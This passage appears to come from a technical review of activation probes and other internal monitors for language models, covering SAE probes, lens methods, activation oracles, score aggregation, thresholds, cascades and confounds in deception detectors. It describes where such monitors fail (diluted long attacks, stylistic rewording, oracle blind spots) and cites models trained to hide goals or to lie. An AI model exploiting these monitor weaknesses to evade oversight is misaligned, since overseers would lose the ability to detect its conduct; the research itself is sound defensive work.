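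Kantamneni and colleagues tested this on 113 yes-or-no tasks, from spotting front-page headlines to judging whether one sentence implies another. They used the hidden state of the last token at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B. For each task, they selected the 16 or 128 latents whose average activation differed most between the two classes and fitted a logistic regression on them. They compared this with five ordinary methods applied to the raw hidden state, including logistic regression and small neural networks.

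Kantamneni and colleagues simulated a practitioner who tries every available method on each task and keeps the one with the best validation score. They compared the practitioner's test performance with and without SAE probes among the options, because comparing the best of many SAE probes with a single baseline would have favoured the SAEs by chance. With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner chose an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance was slightly lower than without SAE probes.

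Kantamneni and colleagues found no overall advantage for SAE probes in the harder conditions where SAEs should have helped most. When they cut the training set to as few as two examples or varied the share of positives from 5% to 95%, adding SAE probes brought no meaningful gain at any setting. They also flipped up to half of the training labels. Because the validation labels were then unreliable too, they compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression, and the SAE probe did no better. On eight tasks with altered test data, such as translated prompts or cartoon characters in place of historical figures, logistic regression generally did better.

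An Anthropic team had earlier reported a small advantage for SAEs on one dataset, using each latent's highest activation anywhere in the prompt. Kantamneni and colleagues had used only the last token. When they adopted the Anthropic team's approach on 60 of their tasks, the share on which the SAE probe won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%, but it fell to 8.7% once the ordinary probes could also use all the tokens. Kantamneni and Engels write in *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* that promising results for SAEs kept disappearing when they looked hard for a strong baseline.

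Smith and colleagues reached a similar conclusion on a task much closer to real monitoring, detecting harmful requests to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. They trained on 4,046 prompts, some disguised with jailbreaks (phrasings meant to get past a model's refusals). The 3,850 prompts in their hardest test set came from other sources and used other jailbreaks. This set also included hard negatives, such as a harmful text accompanied by a request to list synonyms for its key words.

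A linear probe on the hidden state had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training and validation data and above 0.999 on the hardest set. The best single SAE latent could not fit the training data. Probes on around 20 latents did nearly as well as the linear probe on prompts like those in the training data, but distinctly worse on new ones. Smith and colleagues had expected the opposite. Training the SAE further on chat data closed about half the gap.

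Part of the reason is that the SAE discards information. When Smith and colleagues trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstructions instead of the original hidden states, the AUROC dropped by less than 0.002 on familiar prompts but by 0.048 on the hardest set. "Harmful intent" may also not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would give a poor sparse probe. The experiment cannot separate these explanations. The team decided to give SAE research lower priority.

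Newer SAE designs have improved detection only a little. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight designs and found a slight upward trend that was not statistically significant. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) introduced a design that beat its rivals on SAEBench's detection tasks, but its gain on the 113 tasks of Kantamneni and colleagues was marginal. Wu and colleagues found that SAEs were also weaker than simple methods for steering, although *Steering LLMs?* (2026) disputes this. When labelled examples are available, a linear probe is the better starting point for a detector.

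### Finding flaws in a dataset

SAEs are more useful when researchers do not yet know what to look for. While preparing their data, Smith and colleagues noticed that one of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks. The harmless prompts included questions, while the harmful ones were all instructions, so a probe trained on those data could have scored well by detecting punctuation. The researchers removed this and other formatting differences before running their comparison. The SAE therefore helped them prepare the data on which the linear probe scored almost perfectly.

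Kantamneni and colleagues found similar flaws in established datasets. In one that contrasts human text with text from ChatGPT, a latent for full stops and other punctuation had an AUROC of 0.82, because ChatGPT's texts more often ended in a full stop and the human ones in a space. In a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, predictions from a latent for bad grammar repeatedly differed from the labels and were often correct. A vote among three language models on 1,000 of the sentences contradicted 25% of the labels, although native speakers had disagreed with only 13% in an earlier check.

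In both cases, Kantamneni and colleagues later found the flaw without an SAE. They ran the ordinary probe for machine-written text over 2.8 million tokens of general text and saw that it responded most to punctuation. The SAE's advantage is mainly convenience, since its latents often come with labels and separate several causes that a single probe would merge. Researchers can also use a small open model's SAE to inspect data intended for a larger model.

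### Reading hidden states through the vocabulary

A language model already has a direction for each token y in its vocabulary, the output vector u_y. It compares these vectors with the final hidden state to predict the next token. The logit lens compares them with the hidden state at an earlier layer instead and lists the highest-scoring tokens. This needs no training, but it assumes that a direction has the same meaning at every layer, which is roughly true near the end of the network and increasingly false at earlier layers.

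Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, correct for this with the Jacobian lens. They make a tiny change to the hidden state at layer ℓ and measure how the final hidden state changes, at the same token and at all later ones. The Jacobian is the matrix that records these effects, with one entry for each pair of input and output coordinates. They average it over positions and a thousand prompts to get one matrix J_ℓ for each layer. The score for a token y is then

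score = (J_ℓ h) · u_y

apart from a normalisation step. With J_ℓ equal to the identity matrix, this is the logit lens. Averaging matters because the effect in a single prompt depends on what that prompt happens to require, while the average captures the words that a hidden state generally makes more likely, now or later. The score is linear in h, so every word in the vocabulary comes with a ready-made probe.

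Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) gives examples from Claude models. When the model read code with a bug that nobody had mentioned, the lens's list contained "ERROR". When it read search results with a hidden attempt to manipulate it, the list contained "injection" and "fake". For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the list included "spider", which is in neither the prompt nor the answer. Replacing the "spider" component with the one for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6, so the model was using what the lens displayed.

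In a test closer to monitoring, Gurnee and colleagues examined a model that other researchers had trained to please reward models (the systems that grade answers during training) and to hide this aim. "Reward" and "bias" were among the method's top 25 words at the start of the model's replies, even for neutral questions such as "What is 17 times 23?" Neither word appeared for a comparison model without the hidden aim, and neither appeared when the logit lens was applied to the model with it. However, Gurnee and colleagues knew which two words to look for. An auditor who didn't would have had to notice them among more prominent words such as "ai", "chat" and "assistant".

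The lens can miss features and raise false alarms. Its output can only represent concepts that are single tokens, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words, and the output is mostly noise in the first third of the layers. Just mentioning a concept can make it appear in the output almost as strongly as telling the model to concentrate on it. This is a problem for a detector meant to distinguish discussing an attack from planning one.

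The lens also misses information that the model uses routinely. In one passage, the next word had to be an adjective and the model supplied one, but "adjective" appeared in its list only when the model was asked for the part of speech. Gurnee and colleagues warn that training might make a harmful behaviour similarly automatic, and do not claim that the lens is sufficient for monitoring.

An experiment by Gurnee and colleagues may help explain why a direction that detects a concept can fail to control the model's output. They computed a direction for each concept by subtracting the average hidden state of 100 other concepts from the hidden state for that one. They then split this direction into a part made of 16 lens vectors and a remainder. The lens part held only 6–7% of the variance, but swapping it for another concept's lens part put the new concept among the model's top five answers in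 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainders. A direction fitted to hidden states may therefore consist largely of components that have little effect on what the model reports.

### Models that answer questions about activations

An activation oracle is a language model that takes hidden states from another model, the subject, and answers questions about them in sentences, which can express how concepts relate to each other in a way that a list of single words cannot. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) use the standard method, in which the oracle starts as a copy of the subject. They reserve one placeholder in the oracle's prompt for each of the subject's tokens, add the subject's hidden states to the oracle's own at those positions, and train the oracle to answer questions about them. An auditor can then ask the oracle, for example,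 which word the subject is hiding.

A related design, the natural language autoencoder, trains one model to describe a hidden state in words and another to rebuild the hidden state from the description. Gurnee and colleagues note that such tools can express more than their lens, but take much more compute to run and may produce descriptions with no basis in the hidden state.

Bersia and Gaintseva tested whether training an oracle on a particular subject's hidden states makes it better at reading that subject. Their subjects were copies of Qwen3-8B trained to play a guessing game by giving clues to a secret word (leaf, moon, wave, flag or book) without saying it. The table shows how often three kinds of oracle named the secret word for subjects that were trained only on this game and gave clues. The last column also counts answers that another language model judged to be close associates of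 the word.

| The oracle trained on hidden states from | Exact word | Exact or close |
|---|---|---|
| The original model, with no secret | 94% | 99% |
| A subject with a different secret | 71% | 86% |
| A subject with the same secret | 35% | 51% |

The specialised oracle did worst, and the word it missed was the secret of the subject it was trained on. Bersia and Gaintseva built subjects with two secrets, leaf and moon. The oracle trained on the leaf subject gave "leaf" a low probability and "moon" a much higher one, and the oracle trained on the moon subject did the reverse.

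The secret word missing from the oracle's answers was still present in its activations. A linear probe on one of the late layers identified it far more often than chance, though the logit lens often ranked it low. Undoing the oracle's training in layers 18 to 23 alone restored much of the word's probability. A plausible explanation is that a concept present in every training example never helps to choose between answers, so the oracle learns to leave it out.

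The experiment covers one model family and five artificial secrets, and the differences were smaller for models trained to refuse questions about the word. The result is still a concern for auditors, who might naturally try adapting an oracle to a suspect model. Bersia and Gaintseva could detect the blind spot because they had chosen the secrets, but an auditor does not know which word to check. An oracle's failure to report a hidden concept is therefore weak evidence that the model has none.

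## Combining token scores into a decision

A detector that scores every token produces 3,000 scores for a 3,000-token conversation, but a monitor has to make one decision about the whole conversation. An aggregation rule combines the scores into one number, and the monitor flags the conversation if that number exceeds a threshold.

*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples of how combining token scores can go wrong. The paper's probe on Llama-3.3-70B detected conversations that might lead to significant harm. Its score could fall when a harmful request came after a harmless one, as in a prompt that asked for a three-day itinerary for Barcelona and then for instructions on harassing people in the streets. The probe also flagged a conversation about someone who had collected a food delivery through an emergency exit,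 because of the word "emergency". Aggregation rules differ mainly in whether they risk giving too much weight to harmless text, as in the first example, or to a single word, as in the second.

### Six aggregation rules

Let s_t be the score of token t in a text of n tokens, and S the score of the whole text. The simplest rule is the mean:

S = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_n) / n

For a linear probe, this equals the score of the average hidden state. The maximum keeps only the highest score:

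S = max over t of s_t

Two other rules smooth the scores before taking the maximum. The exponential moving average updates a running value e_t at each token, and S is the highest value it reaches:

e_t = γ s_t + (1 − γ) e_{t−1}

With γ = 0.1, each new token contributes 10% of the running value, and the influence of older tokens shrinks by 10% per step. The maximum of rolling means averages the scores in every window of w consecutive tokens and keeps the highest average:

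S = max over t of (s_{t−w+1} + … + s_t) / w

An attention probe learns how much weight each token deserves. It has one vector v for scoring a hidden state h_t and another vector q for weighting it:

S = Σ_t a_t (v · h_t), where a_t = exp(q · h_t) / Σ_j exp(q · h_j)

The weights a_t sum to one, so this is a weighted mean. A monitor can update it as each token arrives, without storing past hidden states. If the new token's share of the total weight so far is β, the running average A becomes A + β(v · h_t − A).

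MultiMax uses several scoring vectors, called heads, and takes a separate maximum for each. In the notation of *Speculative Probing* (2026), slightly simplified, it is

S = max over t of v₁ · φ(h_t) + … + max over t of v_H · φ(h_t)

where H is the number of heads and φ is a small neural network that transforms each hidden state first. In a cyberattack detector, one head might respond to phishing and another to malware, and they could respond at different places in the text.

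### A short attack in a long text

Suppose a text has 1,000 tokens. Ten consecutive tokens contain a request for malware and score 5 each, and the other 990 score −1 each. The mean over the whole text is (50 − 990)/1,000 = −0.94, close to the −1 of a harmless text, but the highest mean over any ten consecutive tokens is 5.

The table shows the same calculation for other lengths and for a harmless text in which one stray word scores 5. The moving average uses γ = 0.1 and starts at −1. For the attention probe, q · h_t is 4 for tokens that score 5 and 0 for the rest, so each token that scores 5 gets about 55 times the weight of any other token.

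| Rule | Attack in 100 tokens | Attack in 1,000 | Attack in 100,000 | Stray word in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | −0.40 | −0.94 | −1.00 | −0.99 |
| Attention | 4.15 | 1.13 | −0.97 | −0.69 |
| Exponential moving average | 2.91 | 2.91 | 2.91 | −0.40 |
| Maximum of rolling means | 5 | 5 | 5 | −0.40 |
| Maximum | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The attention probe does well on the short text but fails on the longest one. Although it gives each suspicious token 55 times the weight of an ordinary one, the 99,990 ordinary tokens together still outweigh the ten suspicious ones. Training only on short texts does not push the probe to learn a larger ratio.

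Rules based on a maximum don't dilute the attack, but a longer text gives them more chances of a false alarm. If each harmless token had a one-in-a-million chance of crossing the threshold, independently of the others, the maximum would flag 0.1% of harmless thousand-token texts and 63% of harmless million-token texts. Real scores are correlated between neighbouring tokens, so the false alarm rate would rise more slowly with length.

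### Probes for million-token prompts

In January 2026, Google DeepMind published a study of probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Google drew on the findings for probes it has deployed in public versions of Gemini. The probes in the study read hidden states from a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash. Most were trained only on short texts: 1,928 attack prompts, 1,206 ordinary prompts and 41 attacks spread over several turns. The short attacks had fewer than 10,000 tokens each.

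The long test prompts ran to about a million tokens. The team made long attacks by placing a harmful request before, after or between code repositories. For each probe design, they trained 100 copies from different random starting points and kept the one with the lowest validation error. They also prompted Gemini models to classify the same texts.

Their best new design, the rolling attention probe, computes an attention-weighted mean within each ten-token window and keeps the highest mean. The table gives error rates in per cent. The last column is a weighted average over all nine test sets, including several not shown.

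| Detector | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Short ordinary prompts flagged | Long ordinary prompts flagged | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 8.58 | 6.06 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 2.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 16.01 | 13.42 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 2.21 |
| Attention, also trained on long texts | 9.40 | 1.34 | 0.6 | 1.17 | 2.38 |
| Rolling attention, switched to MultiMax after training | 8.12 | 1.73 | 0.5 | 1.85 | 2.50 |
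| Rolling attention | 8.58 | 3.03 | 0.7 | 1.23 | 2.64 |
| Attention | 9.98 | 87.88 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 3.53 |
| MultiMax | 15.31 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 7.76 | 5.35 |
| Linear, mean | 13.69 | 99.13 | 1.05 | 0.5 | 6.18 |
| Linear, exponential moving average | 11.37 | 1.73 | 1.01 | 13.55 | 8.63 |

The results follow the pattern of the worked example. The mean and attention probes caught most short attacks but missed nearly all the long ones. MultiMax and the moving average caught almost every long attack but also flagged many long harmless prompts. Rolling attention kept both kinds of error low. AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to raise its score, tried about 2,500 designs and independently produced rules similar to MultiMax. Its final design had a weighted error of 2.53%.

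In the study's results table, prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash has a weighted error of 2.04%, against 2.50% for the rolling attention probe with MultiMax, and Gemini 2.5 Pro also does better than the probe. The table therefore doesn't support the study's claim that this probe outperforms all the language models. The error bars are wide and mostly overlap, however, so the results don't establish which is better. The evidence is much stronger that rolling attention beats the simpler probes. In simulated repeats of the whole selection procedure, rolling attention had a lower error than the ordinary attention probe more than 99.6% of the time, and it always beat the linear probes.

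Training the ordinary attention probe on long texts also solved the problem, but it raised the cost of training 22-fold because the hidden states of so many million-token prompts don't fit in the chips' memory. The cheaper designs also benefited somewhat from long texts, because the team chose the copies and thresholds using validation data that included long attacks and long ordinary prompts. Someone with only short texts could train the same probe but might set its threshold badly.

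The input distribution can also shift in ways other than length. The rolling attention probe missed 26% of the attacks that built up over several turns and 42% of those rewritten as stories.

### Which rule suits which text

On shorter texts, the ranking can be quite different. McKenzie and colleagues introduced the maximum of rolling 40-token means for activation probes, but their best rules were attention, the mean, and a mean weighted by the probe's own scores, probably because the stakes of a conversation depend on all of its words. The plain maximum and the maximum of rolling means nearly matched these rules only on medical texts, where a few specific words may have revealed the answer. The DeepMind team also found that ordinary attention was among the best rules on 12 public datasets whose training and test texts were similar.

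Learning token weights requires suitable data. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports that an attention probe did consistently worse than taking the mean when trained to imitate a safety classifier. An attention probe has to learn which tokens to weight as well as what to detect, and if positive examples are rare, training provides little information about which tokens matter.

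He, Sel and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, argue that rules based on a maximum rely too much on isolated keywords, such as the name of a pathogen, which a biologist and an attacker may both use. They first average scores over the latest 16 tokens, as Anthropic's production classifiers do, and then average the eight highest-scoring windows so that one spike can't decide the outcome. During training, they also penalise uneven scores on harmless texts. At a false positive rate of 1%, the method caught more attacks than strong earlier probes that also score text as it arrives, a relative increase of 35.55%. The gain came on dangerous weapons topics, where conversations average about 3,000 tokens. On general high-stakes conversations of about 300 tokens, the method did slightly worse than the best alternative.

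A combining rule can also fail because the detector was fitted for a different rule. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) took directions fitted on the last token of each text, applied them to every token, and kept the maximum score. AUROC fell in every case. A direction that separates two classes at the end of a text may give meaningless high scores in the middle, where training did not constrain it. Refitting the direction on averaged hidden states changed little.

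### Choosing the threshold

The best threshold depends on how much each kind of error costs. The DeepMind team chose the value that minimised

Σᵢ wᵢ · errorᵢ / Σᵢ wᵢ

over its validation sets. The weight wᵢ was 50 for false alarms on ordinary prompts, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false alarms on hard negatives, such as a student's question about a past breach. One extra percentage point of false alarms on ordinary prompts therefore counted as much as ten extra points of missed attacks. This makes sense because nearly all real prompts are ordinary, while hard negatives are uncommon and flagging a few of them is tolerable.

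The team first gave missed attacks a weight of 1, but the detectors then missed too many. With that weight, the rolling attention probe missed 9.96% of long attacks and flagged 0.37% of long ordinary prompts, compared with 3.03% and 1.23% under the later weight. The choice of weight can therefore change the same design's reported error rates threefold.

Another approach is to fix the false positive rate and accept whatever share of attacks the detector then catches. A developer might collect 10,000 harmless prompts and set the threshold at the score that flags 100 of them. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) set thresholds that flagged 1% of WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. The same thresholds flagged 2.0% to 3.6% of LMSYS, another such collection. Developers therefore need to recheck a threshold whenever the traffic changes, even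 if the detector still usually scores attacks above harmless prompts.

It also matters what counts as one false alarm. If a detector has n independent chances to flag a harmless task, each with probability p, the probability of at least one false alarm is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 5%, this is 40% for ten chances and 64% for twenty. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, therefore set one threshold for the whole text. They take n safe texts that played no part in training, and count a text as flagged if any of its scores crosses the threshold. They then choose the most sensitive threshold that satisfies

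(number of safe texts flagged + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ ε

where ε is the highest acceptable false alarm rate. With 99 safe texts and ε = 5%, at most four may be flagged. On average over possible sets of safe texts, the rate on new texts then stays at or below 5%, provided that they come from the same source. Schirmer and colleagues used scores from separate classifiers, but the procedure works for any score. It was competitive with more elaborate statistical tests, and on wrong solutions to mathematics problems it typically raised the alarm about halfway through.

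A strict limit requires many harmless examples. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, gives the minimum for being confident, with probability 1 − δ, that the false positive rate is at most α:

m ≥ log δ / log(1 − α)

Certifying with 95% confidence that a threshold keeps the false-positive rate within a 5% limit requires at least 59 independent harmless cases, and a 0.5% limit requires at least 598. One of Gao's tests had only 23, too few to certify any threshold even for a 10% limit.

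In another of Gao's tests, a detector read the hidden states of a Qwen2.5-7B agent that had received a malicious instruction and predicted whether the agent would carry it out. Its AUROC was 0.922, but at a threshold meant to give false alarms in 5% of cases, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed in at least one of ten attempts. This can happen because a detector can rank most pairs of harmful and harmless cases correctly and still give its highest scores to harmless ones, and a strict threshold flags only the highest scores. Thresholds meant for 10% produced false alarms in 18.7% to 20.0% of cases. The number of positive cases was just below the minimum of 40 that Gao had set in advance, so the exact figures are uncertain.

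### When attacks are rare

Suppose one request in 10,000 seeks help with an attack, and a detector flags 95% of those requests and 0.5% of harmless ones. Out of a million requests, it flags 95 of the 100 that seek help with an attack and about 5,000 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Only about 2% of the requests it flags seek help with an attack.

This share is called precision. If π is the share of positives in the traffic, then

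precision = π · TPR / (π · TPR + (1 − π) · FPR)

where TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of attacks caught and FPR is the false positive rate. AUROC doesn't involve π at all, so it can't show the problem.

Most test sets contain far more positives than real traffic does, so a larger share of alarms is correct in testing than in deployment. The best probe of McKenzie and colleagues caught 43% of high-stakes conversations at a false positive rate of 1%, and their best language-model classifier caught 55%. About 98% of the probe's alarms would be correct on their test sets, where half the conversations were positive, but only 0.4% would be correct if one conversation in 10,000 were positive.

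Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, measured the effect for detectors that read an agent's tool-call record instead of its hidden states. In the eleven published evaluations they examined, attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples. With attacks at 2%, one of their own detectors had an AUROC of 0.879 but a precision of 0.076, or about 12 false alarms for every true one. Changing the share of hard negatives among the harmless cases moved the precision between 0.039 and 0.117. Estimating the number of false alarms therefore requires knowing what the harmless traffic looks like, as well as how rare attacks are.

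### Cascades

A cascade runs a detector that needs little compute on every input and sends only some cases to a classifier that needs more, such as a prompted language model. If a second stage reviews the 5,095 alarms in the example above and keeps 95% of the true ones and 2% of the false ones, about 90 true alarms and 100 false ones remain. Precision rises from 2% to about 47%, while the share of attacks caught falls from 95% to about 90%. The second stage processes only about 0.5% of the traffic.

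The 2% is an optimistic assumption. The only harmless requests that reach the second stage are those the first stage wrongly flagged, and many of these will be hard negatives. In the DeepMind study, prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 0.3% of short ordinary prompts but 14% of short hard negatives. If the second stage also flagged 14% of the first stage's false alarms in this example, precision would be only about 11%. A developer therefore has to measure the second stage's error rate on the first stage's false alarms.

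Reviewing only the alarms can't recover attacks that the first stage missed. The DeepMind team's cascade therefore used two thresholds, t₀ and t₁. The probe classifies a request as harmless if its score is below t₀ and as an attack if its score is above t₁, and the language model classifies everything in between. To find good pairs of thresholds, the team started with the language model deciding every case. They then moved cases to the probe from the two ends of the score range, always choosing the end that added the least error per language-model call avoided.

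The best cascade combined the rolling attention probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which decided about 8% of cases, although an appendix puts the figure at about 3%. The cascade had a lower error than either the probe or the language model alone, because the probe is sometimes right where the language model is wrong. Passing more cases to the language model increased the error. The team used test data to pick the best point on the curve, so the advantage may be slightly overstated, and the error bars are again wide. Gemini 2.5 Flash was a better second stage than the more expensive Gemini 2.5 Pro at every level of cost.

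McKenzie and colleagues had earlier ranked a batch of texts by probe score and passed those closest to the median to a language model. They then averaged the scores of the probe and the language model. This often performed as well as the language model alone while using a third to a half of the compute. However, the texts near the median are likely to be the uncertain ones only when about half the texts are positive, as in their test sets. If one request in 10,000 is an attack, the requests near the median are plainly harmless.

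In *Calibrate-Then-Delegate*, Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2026) argue that a probe's uncertainty is the wrong criterion for deciding which cases to pass to a language model. In one of their examples, a probe wrongly rated a conversation about damaging someone's car as low-stakes. The language model would have corrected the mistake, but the cascade didn't pass the case on because the probe seemed too confident. In another, the probe correctly rated a wrist scan as low-stakes, but the cascade passed it to the language model, which got it wrong.

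Pona and colleagues instead estimate how much a second opinion would help:

value = P_expert(correct label) − P_probe(correct label)

They compute this on labelled examples and train a second probe to predict it from the same hidden states. They send a case to the language model if the predicted value is above a threshold, set so that the share of cases sent stays within a budget with 90% confidence. With probes on Llama-3.2-1B and a budget of 35% of cases sent to Gemma-3-27B, AUROC was 4 points higher and accuracy 2.8 points higher than with the method of McKenzie and colleagues. The test sets were again half positive. For rare attacks, the second probe would need enough labelled examples in which the first probe fails, and those are the hardest to collect.

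## Checking that the detector measures the named feature

A detector's error rates show how well it separates two sets of texts, but not which difference between them it uses. If harmful prompts come from one dataset and harmless ones from another, the two sets also differ in topic, vocabulary, length and style. Any of these confounds may be easier to detect than harm.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained classifiers to separate a harmful dataset from a harmless one, using the last token's hidden state in the final layer of Gemma, Llama and Qwen models. The classifiers were more than 98% accurate on held-out prompts from the same datasets. But a classifier on Llama-3.1-70B, trained to separate one harmful dataset from everyday instructions, classified only 13% of the requests in HarmBench, another collection of harmful requests, as harmful. One on Gemma-3-27B,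 trained with a different harmful dataset, classified none of them as harmful.

To find out what the classifiers had learned, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of prompts with harmless content while keeping the grammar and length. A question about making a bomb, for example, became one about making bread. The classifiers still flagged 63% to 92% of the rewritten prompts. When GPT-4o then rephrased the same harmless prompts, the classifiers flagged at most 17%, so they had mainly learned the phrasing of requests in harmful datasets.

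Careful data preparation can prevent this, as in the Google DeepMind experiment described earlier, where a linear probe for harmful requests also worked on prompts from new sources.

### A detector that learns role-play

Suppose a developer wants to detect deception and collects deceptive texts by asking a model to play characters who lie. The honest texts are plain answers to factual questions. Suppose also that hidden states have two dimensions, the first for role-play and the second for deception. Role-play has the larger effect, so the deceptive training texts have the hidden state (4, 1) and the honest ones have (0, 0). The difference between the class means is w = (4, 1), and the threshold halfway between the classes is 8.5.

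| Text | Hidden state | Deceptive? | Score | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A character lies about a shipwreck | (4, 1) | yes | 17 | yes |
| A plain true answer | (0, 0) | no | 0 | no |
| A character tells the truth about a shipwreck | (4, 0) | no | 16 | yes |
| A plain answer that the model knows to be false | (0, 1) | yes | 1 | no |

The AUROC is 1 on texts like the first two and 0 on texts like the last two. If the developer adds honest role-play and plain lies to the training data in equal numbers, the class means become (2, 1) and (2, 0). The direction is then (0, 1), the threshold is 0.5, and the detector classifies all four texts correctly.

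*Rift* (2026) describes a probe on Qwen2.5-1.5B that was trained to recognise lies about one subject, such as geography, and then tested on lies about science or history. Every prompt for a lie used the same invitation to play a fiction game, while the honest prompts were short, direct questions. *Rift* acknowledges that the probe may have learned to detect this difference between the prompts rather than the lies. Testing it on a new subject could not reveal the problem, because the template stayed the same.

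### Hard negatives and keyword baselines

Each hard negative tests one alternative explanation for the detector's output. For example, examples of honest role-play can show whether a deception detector responds to role-play itself, but developers will include them only if they have thought of that possibility.

For lies, the strictest hard negatives are honest replies in exactly the same words. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) takes these from Liars' Bench, a collection of 72,863 lies and honest replies written by four open models. In one of the Liars' Bench datasets, a model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question that it answers correctly when under no pressure to lie. Of the 139 lies by Llama-3.3-70B, 125 deny knowledge, while most honest replies claim it. A rule that only checks whether the reply denies knowledge therefore has an AUROC of 0.916 without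 using hidden states.

Al Zami and colleagues built detectors from the difference between a model's hidden states when it plays a deceptive character and when it plays an honest one. One detector flagged 88% of the lies and 95% of the honest denials, but none of the honest claims to know. They kept only the replies that read "I do not know the answer.", which left 78 lies and 112 honest denials. Their three main role-play detectors had AUROCs of 0.71 to 0.72 on these replies.

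Random directions often did about as well, and the top 2.5% of them scored 0.733 or more, so they are a better baseline here than the 0.5 expected from guessing. They can score this high because the lies and the honest denials answer different questions, and the hidden states still carry information about the question. Al Zami and colleagues also fitted a direction for knowledge by placing the same scripted denials after questions that the model could answer and questions that nobody could. This direction scored 0.793 on Llama and beat the random directions there, on Mistral and, narrowly, on Qwen, but not on Gemma.

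A bag-of-words baseline is a classifier that uses only which words a text contains and how often. If it is as accurate as the detector, the test gives no evidence that the detector responds to more than vocabulary. Wang and colleagues trained simple classifiers on single words and short phrases, and most were over 95% accurate on prompts from the same datasets.

If a word-frequency baseline performs poorly, that rules out keywords as a confound, but not other confounds. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) trained probes on Gemma 3 models to detect replies written under an instruction to answer factual questions falsely. The probes had AUROCs of at least 0.998, compared with 0.48 to 0.56 for a word-frequency baseline. But when the 27B model also had to answer in a style such as pirate or robotic, the probe's AUROC fell to between 0.43 and 0.54.

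Kumar reports that adding four styles to the training data raised the average AUROC on four unseen styles from 0.485 to 0.983, and attributes the improvement to the more varied data. However, the probe trained on the added styles also used layer 34 instead of layer 27. A probe trained at layer 34 without those styles already averaged 0.921, so most of the improvement probably came from the change of layer.

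### Control tasks with random labels

A detector with many weights might also succeed by memorising its training examples. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested for this with probes that identify each word's part of speech from the hidden states of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave each distinct word a random label, which it kept wherever it appeared. These labels have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can learn them only by memorising which label belongs to which word. They define

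selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe was 97.2% accurate on the real task and 71.2% on the control, for a selectivity of 26.0. A neural network with one hidden layer was 97.3% accurate on the real task but 92.8% on the control, for a selectivity of only 4.5. The network's high accuracy is therefore weaker evidence about what the hidden states represent. Shrinking its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy on the real task by only 0.1 points.

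Selectivity is an imperfect guide. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb, but has a single label in the control task. The control therefore rewards pure memorisation and doesn't resemble the real task. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one method ranked worst on selectivity, but another test in the same paper suggested the opposite.

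Purely random labels also can't show that the detector in the worked example is tracking role-play. Role-play is a real pattern in the texts, so a probe can learn it without memorising anything, and its selectivity would look high. To test for this, the control labels have to be tied to the suspected confound.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether inserting a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will lead the model to a correct answer. Hidden states from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well from position alone. One control therefore shuffled the labels among hidden states at the same position. All 50 probes beat this control, by an average AUROC of 0.284 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B, so they used more than position.

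### New domains

A detector that has learned a quirk of its training data should fail on data without that quirk. Kumar trained probes on three kinds of deception and tested each probe on all three kinds. The table gives the AUROCs for Gemma 3 27B. In the last dataset, the model's answer contradicts what it appears to believe.

| Trained on | Instructed false answers | Role-play | Contradicted beliefs |
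|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed false answers | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0.15 |
| Role-play | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| Contradicted beliefs | 0.40 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

An AUROC of 0.15 means the honest reply gets the higher score in 85% of pairs. This usually happens when the probe relies on a feature that correlates with deception in one dataset and with honesty in another. Retraining the probes at the layer that worked best for the new dataset did not help on average.

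Different kinds of deception may share a direction even when a probe trained on one kind transfers poorly to others, because narrow training data may not be enough to isolate that direction. Ying and colleagues also found that a probe for one kind of lying had an AUROC of about 0.28 on other kinds of truth, but a single probe trained on all their datasets did well on each. The combined probe was trained on every kind of data it was tested on, so its success does not show that it would work on a new kind.

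### Removing a direction

If a developer can estimate a unit direction u for a suspected confound, they can remove it from the detector's weights:

w′ = w − (w · u)u

In the role-play example, w = (4, 1) and u = (1, 0), so w′ = (0, 1). The corrected detector gives the honest character a score of 0 and the plain lie a score of 1.

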